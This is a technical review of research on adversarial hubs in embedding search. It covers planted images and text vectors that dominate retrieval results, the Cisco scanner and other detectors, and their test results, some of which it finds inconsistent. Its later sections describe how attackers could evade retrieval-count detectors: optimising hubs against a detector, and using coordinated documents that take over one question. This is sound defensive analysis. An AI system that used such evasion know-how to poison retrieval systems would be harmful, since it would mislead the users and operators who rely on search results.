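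Chang and colleagues recommend scanning a flagged document for malicious content. This suits text with hidden instructions, but an altered shoe advert may have no malicious content to find. A reviewer would learn more about a flagged image from the queries that retrieved it. If they include "a bowl of fruit" and "a red double-decker bus", something is wrong with either the image or the encoder. After confirming a hub, the operator can delete it, quarantine it or subtract a penalty from its scores.

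### The scan needs the right queries

All these signals depend on which queries the scan uses. By default, the scanner uses a mix of randomly chosen stored items and centroids of clusters of stored items. It adds real user queries if the operator has some. Habler and colleagues tested it with 10,000 queries, 5,000 of each default type. In a gallery of about 5,000 items, that would require about one cluster per item, and many centroids would then be single stored items unless the scanner reuses a smaller set.

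Using stored items as queries works reasonably well when users search text with text. In an image gallery, however, the scan may use images as queries while users type words. It could then miss a hub built to attract text, because with ImageBind such a hub is hardly more similar to ordinary photographs than they are to each other. Even the attacker's original photograph might not retrieve the hub, because the alteration moved the embedding so far in the example that Freiberger and colleagues measured.

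Habler and colleagues describe a mode for cross-modal attacks, but it needs queries from another modality, and the default sampling, as they describe it, doesn't include any. An operator with an image gallery should therefore supply text queries. A small number is enough to expose a universal hub. In the running example, 100 captions would give the hub 84 hits, compared with an average of 0.4. The query bank that a system already keeps for normalization would also work, though it has the same weakness against narrow hubs.

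Scanning with text and image queries separately would also be better. In a mixed scan of 10,000 queries, one-tenth of them text, a hub that captured 84% of the text queries would get 840 hits, enough to stand out. But if the distance weight uses raw distances, those hits would count for less than hits from image queries, because even matching photographs and captions are far apart.

Sampling queries from the collection makes more sense for finding natural hubs. *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling* presents SamHub, which samples only 10% of the points in a data set and, on many real data sets, finds hubs faster and more accurately than earlier methods. The stored points are the right queries in that setting because a hub is defined as a frequent neighbour of other stored points. An adversarial hub in a text-to-image gallery is instead a frequent neighbour of text queries, which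 the gallery doesn't contain.

### Inspecting the image itself

Freiberger and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognize the visible traces that an attack leaves in an image. The detector runs no searches, so it doesn't need a sample of queries.

They prepared 60,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, all from ImageNet. Half of each set were hubs, built by projected gradient descent to match 25 random ImageNet labels. The other half were unaltered photographs like those the hubs were made from. To limit the computation needed to build 40,000 hubs, they ran 100 steps for each instead of 1,000 and attacked ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model than in their other experiments. They then trained VGG19, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, for one pass through the data to distinguish hubs from unaltered photographs. It classified 99.01% of the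 test images correctly.

Half of the test images were hubs, a far larger share than in a real gallery. Freiberger and colleagues don't report the detector's accuracy separately for hubs and ordinary photographs. If it is the same for both, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 photographs in a gallery of 5,000 with one hub, about as many as the scanner labels HIGH by default. The operator could require more certainty before flagging an image, but might then miss some hubs.

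The detector was trained and tested on hubs made by a single method on a single encoder. It might do worse on hubs made with a tighter perturbation bound or on another encoder. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also add its output to the objective and search for a hub that it accepts. Freiberger and colleagues note another drawback, the need to train and run an additional network.

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, detect tampering without examples of an attack by using CLIP's similarity scores between an image and text prompts. They designed the method for attacks on image classifiers. It might also detect hubs, since a hub matches unrelated prompts unusually well, but it would rely on the same kind of score that the attacker optimizes.

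The operator can inspect an image at upload, before anyone sees it in a search result. Inspection could also catch a hub aimed at a subject missing from the query sample. A retrieval count can also run at upload, much like the quick update for normalization, if the system stores the score of the 20th result for each sample query. Habler and colleagues list checks during indexing as future work.

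## How well hub detection works in tests

Habler and colleagues tested their scanner by planting hubs in three collections and checking how high it ranked them. They measured the results against an alert budget, the share of the gallery that a person would review. With a budget of 0.2%, that person would review the ten highest-scoring images in a gallery of 5,000.

### Ten hubs among 5,000 images

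The image galleries came from Food-101, which has photographs of 101 dishes, and from MS COCO. Each held about 5,000 items, including ten planted hubs. The text collection held 5,005 passages, including five hubs, and came from FiQA, a set of financial questions and answers. A CLIP model embedded the image galleries, and Qwen3, a text encoder, embedded the passages. Habler and colleagues built each universal hub to match 200 varied queries. The scanner then ran 10,000 queries of its own and counted the top 20 results for each.

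| Collection | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Food-101 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| MS COCO | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| MS COCO | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| FiQA | 0.1% | 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

At the 0.4% budget, half of the 20 flags are false, but no detector could do better because the gallery contains only ten hubs. Reviewing ten harmless images is little work. But the percentages rest on very few hubs. A scanner with a 74% chance of catching each hub would still catch all ten in about one test in 20.

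Habler and colleagues repeated the Food-101 test using only the retrieval count, and the scanner found four hubs at a budget of 0.1% and eight at 0.2%. Adding the entropy signal, which measures how widely an item's hits spread over query clusters, raised these numbers to five and ten. The reported gain of 10 to 20 percentage points is therefore one or two hubs. The full scanner found only nine at 0.2%, so either the other signals made it miss a hub or the two runs differed in some other way.

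Habler and colleagues claim that a 0.1% budget was enough to find every planted hub in the image galleries. That is impossible, because 0.1% of 5,010 images is six even when rounded up, and there were ten hubs. They also write that all the hubs ranked above the 99.8th percentile, which would put them in the top ten, but one hub in each gallery ranked lower.

### Hubs without pictures

In the threat that Habler and colleagues describe, an attacker alters an image or a document. They built their test hubs differently. For a set T of target queries, they looked for the vector h of length 1 that maximizes

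Σ sim(h, q), summed over all q in T,

by taking 1,000 gradient steps on the embedding itself. Neither the encoder nor any pixel appears in this formula, and the paper describes no step that turns the finished vector into a picture. The hubs in the image galleries therefore seem to be bare vectors with no altered image behind them.

A search over vectors can produce a hub that points exactly at the targets' centroid. A real attacker has the harder task of finding pixels whose embedding points that way, and the hubs made by Zhang and colleagues only partly aligned with the centroid. An exactly aligned hub will usually collect more hits, which makes it easier to detect.

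Results on text suggest that hubs made of real words are somewhat harder to detect than bare vectors. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested a filter that checks each document before admitting it to a collection of 100,000. The filter counts how many of 5,571 sample queries would retrieve the document, and this check added about 3% to the time needed to store one. In the main test, it caught every hub that was a bare vector. Pathak and Sharma then searched for strings of words whose embeddings were close to some of these vectors. The strings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the vectors they were meant to match. The filter caught 91% of the strings on average, ranging from 79% to 100% over five runs.

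The two hubs that the retrieval count missed on Food-101 are harder to explain. A hub as strong as those that Zhang and colleagues built would come up for more than 80% of queries, and a list of 20 results has room for all ten hubs. No ordinary photograph comes up nearly that often, yet two ordinary photographs outscored two of the hubs. The planted hubs must therefore have come up for a much smaller share of the scan's queries.

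This is probably because the scan drew its queries from the stored images. Habler and colleagues don't say whether they built the hubs to match captions or images. The modality gap would have kept caption-based hubs away from the scan's queries, while image-based hubs had to compete with photographs that already resemble each other closely. A scan that used captions as queries might well find a text-to-image hub more easily than these figures suggest, but the test doesn't measure that.

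### Noise and brittle hubs

To test the stability signal, Habler and colleagues compared their gradient-built hubs with "brittle" hubs, which they made by averaging varied document embeddings. Adding random noise to the queries changed the gradient-built hubs' hits by less than 4% and the brittle hubs' hits by up to 68%.

They conclude that the signal catches brittle hubs but report no detection rate for them. The scanner gives steadier hubs higher scores, so at the default weight a brittle hub that lost 68% of its hits would gain only 0.06 points, compared with at least 0.19 for a steady hub. It is also unclear why averaging should make a hub brittle, since the gradient search also moves toward an average of its target queries.

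The amount of noise is also puzzling. Habler and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.15, and their algorithm adds noise to every coordinate before rescaling the query to length 1. In 512 dimensions, the noise would be about 0.15 × √512 = 3.4 long, more than three times the length of the query. The rescaled query would point about 74 degrees away from the original, and it is hard to see how any hub could keep 96% of its hits. If 0.15 was instead the total length of the noise, the query would turn by less than 9 degrees, a milder test than the scanner's default of about 13 degrees. Habler and colleagues mention no other scaling, so the 4% and 68% are hard to interpret.

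### Collections with many hubs

Habler and colleagues also increased the share of hubs in each collection and added collections of program code and medical abstracts. In these tests, they scored items by retrieval count alone and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hub scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary item. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

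| Collection | Up to 2% hubs | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FiQA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Program code | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Detection hardly declines in the image galleries, but for code it falls most of the way to chance level. Chang and colleagues write in Cisco's announcement that the median-based scores gave consistent results across degrees of contamination, but this is true only of the images.

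A high AUC can still mean a lot of work for a reviewer. In a collection of 5,000 items with 250 hubs, an AUC of 0.92 means that, on average, about 380 ordinary items rank above each hub. Habler and colleagues call detection perfect when hubs make up 2% of a collection or less, but the AUC of 1.00 must be rounded, at least for Food-101, where two ordinary images ranked above two hubs by count.

Crowding is a better explanation for the decline than the one they give, that hubs shift the baseline for normal counts. If 30% of a 5,000-item collection consists of hubs, there are 1,500 hubs for the 20 places in each list, so many of them will get no more hits than an ordinary item. A shifted baseline can't be the cause, because it doesn't change the order of the items, and the AUC depends only on that order. Habler and colleagues consider attacks of 10% or more unlikely, and an operator could notice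 so many new items without a hub detector.

### One million clean passages

To estimate false alarms in a larger collection, Habler and colleagues scanned one million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset drawn from Bing search results, without planting any hubs. The score at the 99th percentile was 2.3, and at the 99.9th it was 5.0. No passage scored above 10, whereas the hubs planted in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. The researchers therefore suggest investigating any item that scores above 10.

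In the audit, this threshold would have raised no false alarms in one large text collection, while a 0.1% budget would have sent 1,000 harmless passages to a reviewer. But the audit can't show whether the scanner would find a hub among a million passages, because the clean passages and the hubs come from different collections. An item's score depends on how many hits the other items get, and the average number of hits per item falls from about 40 in a gallery of 5,000 to 0.2 in a collection of a million. A hub would also compete with 200 times as many items in the larger collection. Planting hubs in the MS MARCO passages and scanning them again would test this directly.

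The scores reported for the planted hubs are inconsistent. Habler and colleagues report z-scores above 20 for them in the image galleries, but the combined scores are between 13 and 17. The combined score counts the z-score at full weight, so it should also be above 20 unless the scanner rescaled it. An operator who applied the threshold of 10 without knowing the scaling could miss hubs or get many false alarms.

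### Hubs aimed at one subject

Habler and colleagues also built hubs for single subjects, penalizing resemblance to queries on other subjects. These hubs had an average spread of 0.06, compared with 0.92 for universal hubs. They planted ten of the single-subject hubs alongside 15 "benign universal hubs" and let the reviewer check ten images. A scan of the whole gallery found none of the planted hubs, but it found all ten when the queries were restricted to the right subject.

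The zero follows from the test's design, because the 15 universal hubs scored higher than the targeted hubs and filled every top place. The targeted hubs still ranked high, with an AUC of 0.995. At that AUC, in a gallery of about 5,000, around 25 other items ranked above the average targeted hub, putting it at about rank 30. The scanner's HIGH label covers the top 50, so it would probably have included most of the targeted hubs. A gallery is also unlikely to contain 15 benign universal hubs, since natural hubs are far weaker. If an attacker planted universal hubs as decoys, the operator could remove them and scan again.

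The restricted scan works only if the defender knows which subject the attacker chose. Otherwise, the defender has to scan every subject. Reviewing ten items for each of the 101 dishes in Food-101 could mean 1,010 images, a fifth of the gallery. For the 40 subjects that Habler and colleagues used in MS COCO, it could mean 400. A fixed score threshold might reduce the number of images to review, but they don't report how many ordinary images stand out in a scan of one subject. The attacker's subject may also not match any one of the defender's categories. It seems most practical to start with subjects where a planted result would do the most harm or earn the most money, such as medical advice or a shop's best-selling products.

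### An independent test on text

Pathak and Sharma, who did not work on the Cisco paper, also ran Cisco's software on their 100,000 text passages. They planted 24 universal hubs and 40 aimed at single subjects, all bare vectors. The software ranked every hub above the ordinary passages, both in a global scan and when scoring each subject separately. This suggests that the basic retrieval count also works in a collection 20 times larger than the Cisco galleries. However, the scan used real questions and cluster centres, so its queries resembled the ones the attacker was targeting.

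Scoring each subject separately did not reliably improve their own filter either, with any of five encoders. They suggest that text embeddings lean in a common direction, so a document that many queries on one subject retrieve tends to come up for other queries too. In this test, no crowd of benign hubs competed for places, and a global scan was enough. The jump from 0% to 100% in the Cisco test therefore seems to come mostly from crowding.

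The exception was a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, where a hub could work well within its subject and still escape both kinds of scoring. Scoring by subject did worse than the global count there, because ordinary documents on that subject also got concentrated hits. The evidence for subject scans is weakest for small subjects far from everything else, where a defender would most want such scans. On one of the five encoders, the filter caught only 58% of the subject hubs, whichever scoring method Pathak and Sharma used.

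Natural hubs cause most of the false alarms. Pathak and Sharma set the filter to flag about 1% of ordinary documents, which meant flagging any document that came up for about four or more of the sample queries. It flagged 86% of the 1,000 strongest natural hubs but only 1.1% of general overviews and definitions. It also flagged 1.2% of a random sample of documents, which would be about 1,200 of the collection's 100,000 passages. Roughly 70% of those would be natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma conclude that counting the queries a document comes up for can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, and that an operator would need to check where a document came from. But a natural hub is also a bad search result that an operator may want to correct.

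### Defences against the Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues tested defences against their Black-Hole Attack, which places many vectors at cluster centres in a text database. They first tried three methods for reducing natural hubs. Z-score normalization standardizes the numbers in each vector. Centred normalization subtracts the centre of the data and rescales each vector to length 1. The noHub method computes new embeddings that spread the items more evenly. The table shows the share of top-10 places that malicious vectors filled. In the column without a defence, the attacker had a copy of the whole database. They presumably used the same attack for the other columns.

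| Collection | No defence | Z-score | Centred | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 83.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 65.4% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 68.7% | 10.0% | 47.3% |
| Recall at 10 | not given | 86–90% | 59–77% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalization made the attack stronger on all three collections, though Li and colleagues say that it fails to suppress the attack. Centring worked best, which fits the geometry, since it removes what all the vectors share. It also reduced recall to between 59% and 77%, a large loss for a search system to accept every day when it may never be attacked. Recall in this table evidently describes a database without malicious vectors, because genuine results could not reach 86% recall with only 17% of the places left.

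A filter based on retrieval counts did much better against the same attacker. Li and colleagues clustered the stored vectors, used 0.1% of each cluster as sample queries, and removed every vector with more than twice the median number of hits. They took the median only over vectors with at least one hit, because the median over all vectors in a large collection would be zero. The filter kept recall at about 95% and took 1 to 17 seconds with an approximate search index.

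They also ran it against an attacker who had no copy of the database and had built the malicious vectors from public questions.

| Collection | Copy of the database: before → after | Public questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The filter fails in the right-hand column because it uses stored passages as sample queries, while the malicious vectors lie close to users' questions. A filter that removes vectors too close to cluster centres has the same weakness. On HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the malicious vectors built by an attacker who had the database, but 13.5% of those built from public questions. Another method examines the top ten results for each query and removes the more tightly packed group. It flagged 73.7% and 58.3% of the two types of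 malicious vector, respectively, but because most of the ten results were malicious, only one to three genuine passages remained.

This is good evidence that a scan needs the same kind of queries that users send. Li and colleagues did not test real questions as sample queries, but a rough calculation suggests that real questions would help. In a collection of five million passages, a 1% attack adds 50,000 vectors. If those vectors fill 93% of the top-10 places, 50,000 questions would give each malicious vector about nine hits on average, and each genuine passage fewer than 0.01. A sample of 3,000 questions would give each malicious vector only about half a hit, so an attack spread over many vectors takes far more queries to detect than a single strong hub.

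### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacker in the Cisco tests did not try to avoid detection, and Habler and colleagues leave such attempts to future work. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already included an attack modified to take the defence into account.

An attacker can only partly hide a universal hub from a detector that counts retrievals, because the hub has to come up for many queries to be useful. Pathak and Sharma found a similar trade-off with subject hubs, which came up for fewer queries when made less conspicuous. Their filter still caught 92.5% of hubs that came up for a quarter of the queries on their subject. It caught only about a third of the weakest hubs they tested that still worked at all, but those came up for 7% of the subject's queries. The trade-off holds only if the detector's queries resemble the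 users' queries.

An attacker who wants to control the answer to one question doesn't need a hub. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested their own filter against a coordinated attack, in which several documents together took over the results for a chosen question though none of them looked like a hub. The best classifier they could train on information available at upload caught 4.2% of these attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor that also used users' queries caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate, but Pathak and Sharma expect attackers to adapt to that too.

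The 4.2% depends heavily on what counts as a legitimate upload. The classifier separated the attacks perfectly from real documents in their natural positions. It failed only when Pathak and Sharma moved the embeddings of real documents to attack-like positions, to represent specialist material that few existing queries cover. How often a real collection receives such material is unknown, so the result is better evidence of a possible limit of upload checks than of their failure rate. The result also concerns text and single questions. Nobody appears to have published a test on a text-to-image gallery that uses an image altered to avoid a retrieval-count detector.
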